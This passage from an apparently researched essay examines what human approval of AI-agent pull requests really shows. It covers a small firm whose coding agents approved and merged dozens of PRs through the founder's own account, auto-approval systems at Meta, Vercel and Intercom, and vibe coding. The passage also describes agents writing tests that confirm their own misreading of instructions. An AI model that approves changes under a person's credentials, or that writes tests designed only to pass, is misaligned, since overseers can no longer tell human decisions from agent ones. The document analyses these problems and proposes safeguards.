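Manji intended his sessions to work this way. Sometimes he made the decision and a session passed it on. Other times he left the decision to a session he had told to review the change adversarially. He didn't record which approvals were which, so he says nobody can establish who made the decision behind each of the 71. He explicitly does not present them as proof that human judgement was absent.

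The transcripts don't show who decided to approve the change, because they include a session's review and its approval command but not whether Manji read the change. Even a typed instruction from him to approve it wouldn't show whether he had opened the diff or was accepting the session's summary.

If every approval from an engineer's account reflected that engineer's decision, a person decided on at least 192 of the 263 merges (73%), and perhaps on all of them. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so he couldn't check whether agents had submitted those approvals too.

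When an agent decides to approve a pull request, the approval can still be evidence of hypothetical endorsement if the agent can identify and stop choices that the responsible person would dislike. If the shop had a written rule that identifiers must be text, a reviewing agent could catch the numeric identifiers. Without that rule, it would have no more information about the team's preference than the agent that wrote the code.

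Uncertainty about who made the decision matters more when people review carefully. Suppose a person made only half of an account's approvals, and the agent that made the rest stopped no unwanted choices. The likelihood ratio then falls from 1/(1 − rd) to 1/(1 − rd/2). For a choice that people usually examine, with r = 0.9 and d = 0.8, the ratio drops from 3.57 to 1.56. With a prior of 0.70, that lowers the posterior from 0.89 to 0.78. For a choice they seldom examine, with r = 0.2 and d = 0.5, the posterior falls only from 0.72 to 0.71. Who decided matters a great deal to an auditor checking whether a second person let the change in, but it may make almost no difference to an agent inferring whether the team likes numeric identifiers.

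### What the two engineers check

On 18 October, Manji asked both engineers how they review PRs that agents built. Neither fully agreed that they had read and understood every changed line, rating their agreement at 3 and 4 out of 5. The first engineer wrote, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

This engineer also uses review agents, which read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings against real data or files and decides whether to block the change. So a human makes the decision, and is fairly well informed about the problems the agents raised. But Manji points out that someone who validates an agent's findings may miss the same problems the agent missed.

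The text of an approval is also weak evidence that the reviewer read the changes carefully, because an agent may have drafted it. On 14 October, one of the engineers approved eight PRs within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters.

Some very quick approvals follow an earlier review of the same code. Bashi AI had configured GitHub to dismiss an approval when someone pushed new commits. This happened 106 times from 28 September onwards, and in 29 of those cases the new commit only brought the branch up to date with the main branch. The first engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort". The approval on the merged revision may therefore have taken seconds, while the earlier approval, which followed a real review, appears in the history as dismissed.

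The record differs most clearly from the decision in two approvals that the first engineer gave on 16 October "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both PRs were merged through Manji's account without the fix. For one of them, the engineer later opened the fix as a separate PR. The engineer had examined a particular behaviour and objected to it, but anyone counting approvals would think the engineer had accepted it. Manji recommends putting conditions in a request for changes, which blocks the merge, because the rule that counts approvals doesn't check their text.

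Both engineers said that their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the diff. The first found a test that had passed in the automated checks but failed in three of five runs on a local machine. The second gave the example of testing boundary values, the extreme inputs at which code often breaks. Checks like these are evidence that the reviewer endorsed the code's behaviour. The second engineer also looks for overengineering, which is closer to judging implementation choices, but a numeric identifier is unlikely to count as overengineering.

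### The weight of one company's records

Bashi AI is a single company with one repository, and the period in which all merges into the main branch met the rule lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and wrote the paper. Claude helped with the writing and the data analysis. The only two respondents work for Manji, so they may have softened their criticism. No auditor or other outsider has checked the results.

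The central finding is still fairly credible because it doesn't flatter Manji, who admits he can't say which approvals in his own name he decided on. An outsider could hardly have discovered this, because GitHub's records look normal and the transcripts were on his machine. The finding doesn't show how common the practice is. A company that never gives agents its developers' credentials wouldn't have the problem, while one that lets dozens of developers' agents approve PRs might have it much worse.

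### Bots that carry out people's decisions

Conversely, a bot's name can appear on a merge that a person decided on. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, reconstructed the history of 29,585 closed PRs from AIDev's curated subset, recording which account made the first commit and which performed the merge. They distinguish the executor of a merge from the decision-maker, and the platform logs only the executor.

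Automation performed 54 of the merges, or 0.24%. In 33 of these, a person had completed a review before the bot merged the PR, so the bot was probably carrying out that person's decision, though the logs don't show how thorough the review was. The other 21 had no recorded review. People may still have decided to merge some of those, for instance by turning on auto-merge, but the logs don't show which merges a person decided on and which an agent made on its own.

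Chung and Hassan treat the 21 as an upper bound on autonomous merging and conclude that people hold almost all the authority to merge. But the bound covers only merges from accounts that look automated. Their method classes an account as an agent if GitHub labels it a bot or if its name contains a word such as "copilot" or "codex", and as human otherwise. It would presumably have counted Manji's account as human, and so also the 317 merges that account made from 28 September. His transcripts show that sessions issued the command for 262 of them.

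The conclusion may be roughly right for mid-2025, when most of their PRs were created and, as they note, most coding agents didn't offer merging by default. In 2026, it would be unsafe to assume that a person made a decision just because it was recorded under a person's account.

Researchers can look for other traces of agents behind people's accounts. *AgenTag* (2026) reports that at least 5% of the PRs that AIDev labels as human disclose help from an agent, and that a PR's wording often reveals undisclosed help. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) detects agents' reviews by vendor-controlled accounts and telltale text in the comments. An approval without text, submitted from a developer's account, has neither. *Agent or Human?* (2026) advises the makers of coding agents to record an agent's part in a commit when it happens, because later detection can't recover a signature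 that someone has removed. Such a record seems even more important for approvals, which leave so little to analyse.

### Records that would show a human decision

Manji first proposes giving agents their own identities on the platform. Readers could then at least see which approvals came from software, as when an administrator deliberately lets GitHub's Copilot approve PRs. Separate identities also make other rules possible. For example, GitHub can refuse to count a requester's approval of Copilot's work only because it can tell the requester from Copilot.

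Separate identities aren't enough, because on GitHub the permission that lets an account open PRs also lets it submit reviews, so an agent with its own account could still supply the required approval. The approval rule also has to exclude agents. A team can do this by naming only people in a code-owners file, which lists who is responsible for which parts of the code, and requiring a code owner's approval. The rule described in GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) could probably serve the same purpose, since it requires approval from a named team for chosen files, and that team could consist entirely of people.

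People would also have to keep agents from using their approval credentials. If an agent can use a developer's login, a rule that counts only people's accounts will count the agent's approvals as the developer's. Similarly, an agent's note that its user agreed is only the agent's claim. Manji argues that a record of a decision is independent evidence only if it comes through a channel the agent can't use. Agents could still open PRs and push code, and they could merge after an approval that demonstrably came from a person.

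Bashi AI hasn't tested this arrangement. Three days after the study ended, its agents were still using Manji's account, although he planned to change that before the audit.

Published standards already distinguish people from software. SLSA's *Source*, a specification for showing how source code was produced, defines a "trusted person" as a human and a "trusted robot" as automation with authority in defined contexts. At its highest level, two trusted persons must agree to each change to a protected branch, and their agreement must cover the final revision. The 71 merges at Bashi AI would appear to meet this requirement, but nobody can tell whether they did.

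Better authentication reduces doubt about who made the decision behind an approval, but doesn't remove it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes proof that the holder of a cryptographic key authorised an action from proof that a person understood and intended its effect. Signatures can prove authorisation, but proving understanding and intent remains an open problem that more cryptography can't solve. For example, a fingerprint scan at every approval would show only that the developer was present.

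A record of who approved is also hard to interpret unless the team has said what approving means. The Linux kernel's *Submitting patches* defines what a reviewer states by offering a "Reviewed-by" line for a patch. She states that she has carried out a technical review, has raised any problems with the submitter and is satisfied with the response, and believes the change is worthwhile and has no known issues that would count against including it. She doesn't guarantee that the code works. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add "Signed-off-by", a different line that certifies the submitter's legal right to contribute the code. The person who submits AI-generated code must review all of it, add that line personally and take full responsibility. Both lines are plain text, so they are reliable only if people and agents follow the rules.

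PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to help get approved PRs merged into PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. When a maintainer approves a PR, the tool treats its exact current code and all the visible text on its page as safe to show the model. It stops if anything later arrives from an untrusted source. The approval is a human decision that software then carries out, but the tool uses it to determine which content to trust, so a later author can't infer a preference about coding style from it.

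Even the kernel's unusually explicit statement wouldn't show what the shop's developer thinks of numeric identifiers, because it allows that "there may be things that could be improved" in a patch the reviewer accepts. The PR would have to name the format to record her view of it. The shop could have its agents list the choices that a request left open and ask the developer about each one. She would accept it, reject it or mark it as "no preference" from an account the agents can't use. She wouldn't have the patience for forty choices in every PR, so the agents would have to pick the few that other code is likely to copy.

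## What reviewers and organisations say approval covers

Few projects define approval as explicitly as the Linux kernel does. Elsewhere, what an approval covers depends on what the reviewer meant by it, so researchers have to ask reviewers. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, from the University of Saskatchewan, surveyed 239 people from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written PRs. It reports what convinces them to approve a change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, examines what makes them willing to review one at all. The papers have the same authors and identical sample figures, so they evidently describe the same survey, and agreement between them is not additional evidence.

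Respondents answered matched questions about PRs written by people and PRs generated mainly by AI. The rows about accepting a change come from *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, and the others come from *Plausible Is Not Enough*.

| Answer | Human-written PR | AI-written PR |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to approve: I can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Enough to approve: tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
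| If I can't verify one part in time, I block the PR | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| If I can't verify one part in time, I approve and document the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Unclear ownership is a main reason to pause my review | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Likely to accept a low-risk cleanup that passes its tests, without more explanation | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Likely to accept a refactoring that passes its tests, without more explanation | 52.3% | 19.7% |

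### What reviewers say they check

For AI-written PRs, most respondents chose the standard of reasoning through the critical cases, which mainly concerns behaviour. A reviewer applying it to the shop's orders endpoint would ask what happens when a customer requests someone else's orders. She would consider the identifier format only if she knew that JavaScript mishandles very large numbers and counted that as a critical case.

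Respondents also ranked eight review activities by how much time they spend on each. For AI-written PRs, running the code moved up by about one place on average, while weighing design and maintainability moved down by about half a place. The stricter review these respondents describe may therefore raise r for behaviour and lower it for implementation choices. But the ranks are relative, so respondents may still spend as many minutes on design as before.

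Willingness to accept a change dropped most for refactoring, which rewrites code without changing its behaviour. Rahman, Alam and colleagues attribute the drop to doubts about whether the behaviour stays the same, which passing tests may not settle. So although refactoring consists entirely of implementation choices, the drop may not mean that reviewers care most about how agents write code.

Some answers do concern choices a request leaves open. Of the 158 respondents who said AI-written PRs were harder to approve, 64 mentioned missing project context, such as undocumented constraints, existing patterns and earlier technical decisions. A reviewer who looks for these could well notice that the rest of the shop's code returns identifiers as text.

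Many reviewers also screen AI-written PRs before reading the code. Among respondents, 66.5% require passing tests first, 56.9% want a clear description, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. If a PR has a vague, generic AI-written description, 64.9% postpone or skip it. This screening has little to do with numbers or text, so it doesn't make the PRs that pass it and get merged better evidence about the format.

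### Flattering and unflattering accounts

Respondents may have described themselves as more careful than they are, since it's embarrassing to admit approving code one hasn't understood. The questionnaire always asked about human-written PRs first and put the matching question about AI-written PRs on the same page, which may have led people to exaggerate the contrast. In the question about accepting changes, the AI version asked specifically about additional human explanation. Rahman, Alam and colleagues therefore treat those gaps between answers about human-written and AI-written PRs as upper bounds on the effect of authorship.

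Recruitment probably favoured careful reviewers too. From AIDev's repositories, the team contacted only developers who had posted at least one review comment, which excluded anyone who always merges without commenting. It also recruited from mature open-source projects and through LinkedIn. The 55.2% therefore can't be used to estimate r on GitHub, where Duma and colleagues found human participation in only 15.9% of agent-written PRs.

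The practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues analysed are less positive about code review. The researchers gathered 38,709 public documents, kept those about code review from 2025 or 2026, and drew a random sample of 3,100 (1,837 Reddit threads and 1,263 web articles). Three language-model annotators labelled the texts and attached a verbatim quote to each label. One was neutral, one looked for ways AI might weaken review, and one looked for ways it might strengthen it. The researchers then built their theory from the resulting 4,838 labels, largely by hand.

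Some of these practitioners describe reviewers who skim hundreds of AI-written PRs or start rubber-stamping when they burn out. Others distrust AI output and slow down, including one who wrote, "I read every line like it's a puzzle." Most of the quoted accounts of skimming describe other people, while the careful reader describes their own reviews. People may exaggerate both their colleagues' carelessness and their own diligence.

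Agarwal and colleagues warn that early adopters with strong opinions write more than others, that vendors promote their products, and that AI may have written some of the posts.

Both sources show that reviewers differ widely. Half of the survey's respondents applied the same approval criterion to human-written and AI-written PRs, and a reviewer who reads every line may work in the same repository as one who skims. It helps to know who approved a PR and how that person usually reviews.

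### A project that sends approved changes back

Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for running database queries, and describes in detail how he reviews PRs in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026). He reports that the project had about 300 open PRs in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first PR each month more than tripled between June and October, and one account opened 12 PRs in under three hours.

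Lamb used to feel that he owed every contributor a review, because opening a PR took effort and showed commitment to the project. He now tries to match his effort to the author's. The project limits contributors without write access to three open PRs at a time, not counting drafts, and declines PRs from unsupervised agents. Lamb uses a script to find prolific authors who probably put little effort into each PR. He closes their PRs much more readily if they leave review comments unanswered or reply with unedited agent output.

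These rules protect reviewers' time, but they don't by themselves make a merge better evidence about the code. Lamb's second reading is more informative. He tries to read PRs that someone has already approved, and he requests changes before the merge if something is unclear or doesn't make sense for the system as a whole. One PR started with more than 1,200 changed lines, and the project eventually merged a 191-line version that showed the change in behaviour clearly. In another case, several authors had each added a special case to the planning of subqueries (queries inside other queries). Each patch caused new bugs, so the project stopped accepting such patches and began work on a general design.

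These refusals concern how contributors wrote the code as well as whether it worked, so d is clearly above zero for some implementation choices. As an invented example, suppose the first approver examines a choice in 20% of cases and stops half of the unwanted ones they examine. Their approval raises a prior of 0.70 to 0.72. If Lamb then examines the choice in 60% of cases and stops 80% of the unwanted ones he examines, an unwanted choice passes both reviews with probability 0.9 × 0.52, or about 0.47, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.14 and a posterior of 0.83. A repository that merges 96% of proposed choices couldn't get above 0.73 from the same prior, however closely its maintainers read.

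Nearly all of the gain in this example comes from Lamb's reading, and he can't read everything. He writes that maintainers increasingly seem to approve PRs on a coding agent's approval alone, which lowers code quality. A DataFusion merge is therefore most informative if the record shows that he, or someone who reviews as he does, asked for changes.

### The argument for letting agents inspect the code

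Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that projects should stop requiring people to read routine changes. For the argument to hold, agents only have to review better than the busy people they would replace.

A person usually reads the diff, while an agent can also read the whole file, the test suite and the history of every function involved. It can fix a problem and rerun the tests, and it doesn't get tired. People struggle to find a subtle error in hundreds of plausible lines, so they approve code because it looks right and passes the tests. As agents write more code, the review queue grows and each review gets shallower. Mandatory human approval then delays the work and creates a false sense of security.

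Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change and that a person step in when the agent is uncertain or the change is risky enough. People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. Developers would spend more of their time specifying what they want and judging the results.

The experiment in which unaided reviewers found only half of the planted problems supports Monperrus's low opinion of human review. The evidence that agents would review better is weaker. Monperrus presents no new data and relies partly on SWE-bench, where the best agents solved more than 70% of tasks by late 2025. But the maintainers in METR's study would have refused many patches that passed its tests, so passing them doesn't show that an agent can judge what a team would accept. Monperrus also acknowledges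 that an agent may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code.

Some of Monperrus's own evidence suggests that human review has a use that agents can't easily take over. He cites Bacchelli and Bird's finding that review comments are mostly about style, small improvements and intent, not deep bugs. Although this counts against human review as a way to find bugs, developers also use style comments to tell each other which implementation choices they prefer. A reviewing agent can't enforce a preference that nobody has stated.

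Some practitioners have people review the intent of a change but not every line. One in Agarwal and colleagues' sample said, "You are no longer reading every line. You are now an auditor." Such a reviewer can sincerely endorse the goal of the orders endpoint and the checks it passed. Agarwal and colleagues propose that this kind of review leaves a team understanding less of its own code, even when reviewers pay close attention, because they focus on the purpose and architecture of the change.

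### Approval by software at Meta

Meta already merges many changes without human review. Its developers each submitted 51% more changes than a year earlier, and Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, attribute over 80% of the growth to AI agents. The share of changes that reviewers looked at within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that can approve and merge low-risk changes. (Meta calls a PR a "diff", hence the name Risk Aware Diff Auto Review.)

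An AI-written change has to pass three layers of checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting controls, and code that needs additional reviews. They also require that the change come from an automated source Meta has vetted.
2. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in the live service. Sources with a strong safety record qualify if the change is among the safest 50%, and most others only if it's among the safest 20%.
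3. A language model reads the code and sorts each part of the change into safe or risky categories. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that everything is safe, and any sign of risk sends the change to a person.

An approved change then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. Organisations within Meta can adjust the thresholds. One effectively skips the risk score for automated changes and relies on the language model's review.

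Many of these changes come from an agent that works from prewritten prompts, each for one kind of task. A prompt qualifies for automatic merging only if, over the previous 60 days, its changes caused no incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. Automatic merging therefore depends partly on earlier human decisions. But once most of a prompt's changes merge automatically, people have fewer chances to reject them, so a low rejection rate becomes less reassuring.

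RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. Meta designed the system to select low-risk changes, so these rates would probably be low even if the language model's review added nothing. Adams and colleagues call their before-and-after comparison observational, not a causal estimate.

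### What the risk checks leave out

The risk score predicts incidents, not whether a developer would have written the code differently. The language model's safe categories include refactoring that preserves behaviour, removal of unused code, formatting and logging. RADAR sends people the changes whose behaviour might cause trouble and merges many of those that consist only of implementation choices. That makes sense for preventing incidents, but these merges provide almost no evidence of which choices Meta's developers prefer.

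Scripted changes are an exception. To replace an old function call throughout the code, an engineer at Meta can write a script that makes the same kind of edit everywhere. Reviewers vet the script once, and RADAR then merges its changes without a language model reading each one. Because people have considered the implementation choice itself, the merges can reflect a real endorsement of it. But they all rest on one decision, so if vetting the script gives a likelihood ratio of 5, the ratio remains 5 however many files the script edits.

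### Other organisations that let software approve

PyTorch (2026) announced plans for an open-source reimplementation of RADAR in its May playbook for AI coding. The result, GreenLight, lets an AI reviewer approve PRs from PyTorch's own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). Since a maintainer submits the PR, someone the project trusts has at least decided to propose the change. InfoQ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the code-analysis company Sonar describe similar approaches in which people still review risky changes.

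PyTorch's playbook also raises the possibility of merging code that nobody has reviewed if a person has reviewed its verifier, a program that checks whether the code does its job. PyTorch had no precedent for this in May. The reviewer would know exactly which behaviour the verifier requires and could endorse that, but would know nothing about the choices in the code unless the verifier tested for them.

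The web-hosting company Vercel uses a classifier to sort PRs into low and high risk. Its article *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how an agent approves low-risk PRs, and the agent's approval satisfies the repository's protection rules. High-risk PRs still need a human reviewer, and engineers can request one for any PR they submit. The classifier must quote lines from the diff before giving a verdict, and it defaults to low risk if it finds no evidence of danger. Vercel reports that it marks 93% of PRs affecting data integrity as high risk, but only 0.2% of styling PRs. The classifier assesses risk, not whether the team likes the code.

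*AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, reports that agents drive over 93% of PRs in its two main codebases, and that over 19% of PRs merge on an automatic approval with no human reviewer. The company argues that small, frequent changes are safer because engineers can find and undo a problem quickly. On this reasoning, merging a change relies partly on someone noticing if it goes wrong. That works better for an endpoint that crashes than for an identifier format that causes trouble only after a year.

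GitHub lets other teams set up a similar arrangement through an option to count its AI reviewer's approvals. An administrator who turns it on has decided that such approvals are good enough for code to be merged, but may never see the PRs that then merge.

### Comparing what people endorse

All these organisations use the word "approval", but the people involved have considered very different things.

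| What happened before the merge | Entry | Behaviour | Implementation choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer reasoned through the critical cases | This PR | The cases she considered | Those she happened to notice |
| Lamb had an approved PR rewritten | This PR | What he could follow in the code and tests | The parts he discussed or asked to change |
| A reviewer checked the intent and the test results | This PR | The goal and what the tests cover | Usually none |
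| A person reviewed only the verifier | This PR | What the verifier demands | Only those the verifier tests |
| RADAR approved an AI-written change | A class of low-risk changes | An acceptable level of risk | Usually none |
| RADAR merged the output of a vetted script | Everything the script produces | The scripted edit | The scripted edit |

When software approves a PR, a person has usually endorsed a policy rather than the PR itself. The engineers who set RADAR's thresholds decided to let in changes of a certain kind, but they need not like every change that qualifies. Someone could reasonably say that Meta endorses the entry of all 331,720 changes, but that doesn't mean anyone at Meta prefers how the code in a particular change is written.

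Sorting changes by risk also affects what people look for in the PRs they still review. If the shop adopted such a system, the orders endpoint would probably go to a person because it exposes customer data, and that person would mainly check who can see the orders. A few weeks later, an agent might move the code that formats identifiers into a shared function without changing what the endpoint returns. The system would probably classify this as a safe refactoring and merge it without human review, even though the shared function makes later endpoints much more likely to return numbers too.

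## Vibe coding and code that no person has read

Engineers at Meta decided which kinds of change could be merged without a person reading them. Many people now build whole programs without reading the code or ever making such a decision. They prompt an AI and judge the result by running it, a practice called vibe coding.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. He described accepting every change without reading the diffs, pasting error messages back to the model without comment, and asking for random changes when a bug wouldn't go away. The code grew beyond what he usually understood, which he considered acceptable for throwaway weekend projects. In *Vibe Coding*, Fowler (2026) reprints the post and treats the phrase "forget that the code even exists" as the key to the definition.

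### How the meaning widened

The term's meaning began to shift within weeks. In March 2025, Fortune's *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work* (2025) presented vibe coding as a way for people who can't program to make apps. The same month, Willison objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025) that people were using the term for any code written with AI help. In *Vibe engineering*, he later proposed that name for professional work on production software.

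In a February 2026 post, which gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reproduces, Karpathy recalled that models had been weak enough in 2025 that people mostly vibe coded for fun. He introduced "agentic engineering" as a name for more serious work. Fowler prefers the term "agentic programming" when developers let a model write all their code but still review it and care about its structure, though he notes that many people call this vibe coding too.

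Research also uses the wider sense of "vibe coding". *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources. Its minimum definition requires only that a person states what they want in ordinary language and a model writes and revises the code. In a stricter form, which adds Karpathy's two features, the person also reads little or no code line by line and decides whether to accept it mainly by how the program behaves.

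A developer may therefore have read every line of a project they describe as vibe coded. Some projects that nobody describes as vibe coded also contain unread code. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, admits that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for production, and feels guilty about it. Only the narrow sense of the term helps in judging endorsement, because it describes what the person considered.

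### How many people skip the reading

Two qualitative studies from 2025 describe vibe coding but can't show how common it is. *Good Vibrations?* set out to build a theory of the practice from interviews and from posts on Reddit and LinkedIn, where enthusiasts and critics probably write more than everyone else. *Vibe Coding in Practice* reviewed blogs, forums and technical reports. It found that people mostly wanted speed and easier access to programming, and that their checks were informal. Some ran the code once to see if it worked, some asked the AI to find its own mistakes, and some skipped checking.

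*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) followed up that review with a survey of 162 vibe coders, split evenly among non-developers, novices and professional developers. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it. The most common answer among novices was "often", and the only respondents who said they never check were non-developers.

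However, people can check code without reading it. The typical respondent in every group agreed that they "test or review" AI-generated code carefully, but someone could truthfully say that after trying every button without opening a file. So we can't tell from the survey how many people read the code.

Non-developers were more likely than professionals to reprompt instead of debugging, and more likely than either other group to give up because they couldn't understand the code. These differences disappeared once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much people used AI and how much they coded without it. People who spent more hours a week coding without AI checked AI-generated code more often. Practice may make checking easier, or people who like to understand their code may also like writing it.

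Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). It found that 48% always verify AI-generated code before committing it, though here too "verify" may just mean running tests. It also found that 48% had used AI for "vibe coding / creating new projects with mostly AI-generated code", which is vibe coding in the wide sense.

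By contrast, Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that nearly 72% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey said vibe coding wasn't part of their professional work, and another 5% rejected it emphatically. Stack Overflow defined vibe coding as generating entire applications from prompts. The surveys asked different questions of different people, so they don't show that vibe coding has become more common.

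Most professionals say they supervise their agents. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in April 2026. It found that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot and that 60% block system changes they haven't approved. But people can approve changes without reading them, as Karpathy did by always clicking "Accept All".

### Hobby projects, prototypes and production

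Fowler recommends vibe coding mainly for disposable software that only its author or a few informed collaborators will use. Willison considers it irresponsible when other people would suffer from the bugs. Fawzy and colleagues asked people what they use vibe coding for, allowing more than one answer, and found that people don't keep to these limits.

| Use of vibe coding | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
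|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby or creative exploration | 64.8% | 53.7% | 35.2% |
| Work of any kind | 27.8% | 31.5% | 68.5% |
| Prototypes or demos | 9.3% | 24.1% | 27.8% |
| Production tasks at work | 16.7% | 14.8% | 33.3% |

Nine of the 54 non-developers used vibe coding for production tasks and only five for prototypes. Those numbers are too small for a firm comparison, but someone who has never programmed may not think of a first working version as a prototype. Of the publications Siddeeq and colleagues reviewed, 56 discuss vibe coding in prototyping and 43 in production. These counts don't show how many projects of each kind exist.

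@IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), a Japanese article on the Sonar survey, reports that 88% of developers use AI for prototypes, 83% for non-critical production software such as internal tools, 73% for customer-facing applications and 58% for mission-critical services. If the 73% and the 52% who don't always verify AI code are shares of the same respondents, at least 25% are in both groups (73% + 52% − 100%). But they may skip verification only on prototypes, so we can't conclude that a quarter of developers give customers unverified code.

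### A booking page

Suppose the owner of a hair salon asks an agent to build a page where customers can book appointments. She tests it by booking a haircut for Tuesday at 15:00, gets a confirmation, and sees that the slot is no longer available. She asks the agent to enlarge the buttons and block Monday bookings, tests the page again, and puts it online without ever opening the code.

She has endorsed putting the page into use, the behaviour she saw, and some visible implementation choices, such as the size of the buttons. She may have thought about those choices more than a professional reviewer would, because she looked at each version.

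The agent also made choices she couldn't see. It stored her appointment as the text "2026-11-03 15:00", with no time zone. If the email service fails, the code hides the error and still shows the customer "Booked". The calendar uses a library that its maintainers have abandoned. The owner has endorsed none of these choices, because she didn't know about them. Because r is 0 for them, her keeping the page is no evidence that she approves of them.

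She may still have views that someone could find out by asking. She would probably object if the page showed "Booked" but the customer never received a confirmation email. To answer the question about time zones, she would first need an explanation, for example that a reminder service on a server abroad might text customers at the wrong hour. She probably doesn't care which library draws the calendar as long as the page keeps working, so a developer deciding later whether to replace it would have no preference of hers to follow.

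### Approval through use

One could object that using software is a form of approval, and perhaps a better one than reading the code. An owner who has relied on a booking page for months has seen it handle real customers, whereas reviewers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment found only half of the planted problems by reading code. Willison now cares more about whether somebody has used a program every day for two weeks than about the quality of its tests and documentation.

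The objection is right about anything that use reveals. If a fault affects a share q of bookings, the probability that it appears at least once in n bookings is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose the salon takes 140 bookings in two weeks. A fault that affects one booking in 20 is almost certain to appear, while a fault that affects one in 1,000 has a 13% chance of appearing. If the owner would notice any fault that appeared and have it fixed, two weeks without a complaint from her are very strong evidence that the page doesn't have the frequent fault (a likelihood ratio of about 1,300), but very weak evidence that it doesn't have the rare one (1.15).

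In practice she won't notice every problem. She'll find out about a double booking when two customers arrive at once. But a page that lets any visitor download the customer list still works for everyone who books a haircut. The hidden email error causes no trouble until the email service fails, and even then the owner sees the booking in her calendar. Using the page doesn't directly show her how the code is structured either, because tidy and tangled code can produce the same page. She would notice bad structure only when a small change took a long time or broke something else.

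Willison compares unread agent code to an image-resizing service built by another team in the same company, which he would rely on without reading its code unless something went wrong. That seems reasonable, but relying on the service doesn't mean he endorses how the other team wrote it. He also points out that Claude Code, unlike a team, has no professional reputation to protect.

He trusts Claude Code because of its track record with him. He is confident that it will correctly build an endpoint that runs a database query and returns the results as JSON. That record is a reason to expect the next endpoint to be correct, but his accepting it unread adds no evidence that it is.

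### Tests written by the same agent

Suppose the salon owner's agent also wrote 60 tests, and they all pass. They show that the code matches the agent's interpretation of her instructions in the cases they cover. She told it that the salon closes at six, meaning that the last customer should have left by then, but the agent interpreted this to mean that the last appointment can start at six. Its test checks that the page accepts a booking at 18:00 and refuses one at 18:30, so the test passes even though the code is wrong.

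If someone else had written the tests from her request, they might have expected the page to refuse 18:00. That test would have failed, and somebody would have had to ask her what she meant. Agents can also run the code and copy its output into the test as the expected result. The test then passes even if the code is wrong.

Tests like these can still catch crashes and later accidental changes to the closing time. Siddeeq and colleagues found 22 evaluations of automatic tests and similar checks on AI-generated code. Seven reported a benefit, seven had mixed results and four found that the checks fell short. In one of those four, generated tests made repairs worse, and in another, the code passed its functional tests but still had security problems.

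The owner could spot mistakes by reading the names of the tests, since she doesn't need to know how to program to see that "accepts a booking at 18:00" is wrong. If she doesn't read them, the tests may mislead the next developer. People usually write a test to protect a behaviour, so a test for 18:00 makes it look as though someone at the salon chose that time.

### What the repository shows afterwards

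The agent's commits may carry the owner's name, and there may be no PR, because she can push changes straight to the main branch. If the agent does open a PR and she merges it, the PR looks like any other merged without review.

Willison says that in half an hour he can now produce a repository with a hundred commits, a beautiful readme and comprehensive tests. He says it looks identical to a project built with great care, and that he can't tell the difference even in his own work. A tidy commit history used to be good evidence of care because it took so much effort to produce. It is much weaker evidence now that careless projects can have one too.

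Saved prompts would restore some of the lost information. The salon owner's prompts would show that she asked for no bookings on Mondays and said the salon closes at six, so a later developer could recognise the mistake about 18:00. They would also show that she never mentioned time zones, which would be useful to know before an agent copies the time format into a reminder service.

A full record of the session would add the agent's explanations and her replies. If the agent asked whether it could store times without a time zone and she said yes, she at least considered the question. But if the agent mentioned the format in the middle of a long summary and her next message was about the buttons, she may not have read that part. Like Manji's transcripts, the record wouldn't show whether she had opened the code in another program.

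Saved sessions can also contain private details, such as a customer's name in a pasted error message, so the salon might not want the sessions in the repository. A short file listing what the owner asked for would avoid most of that risk and still separate her decisions from the agent's. Nobody seems to have tested how well such records work. Siddeeq and colleagues found 25 sources that discuss tracking where code came from, but none of the 38 safeguard evaluations they identified covered that tracking.

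## What coding agents take from existing code

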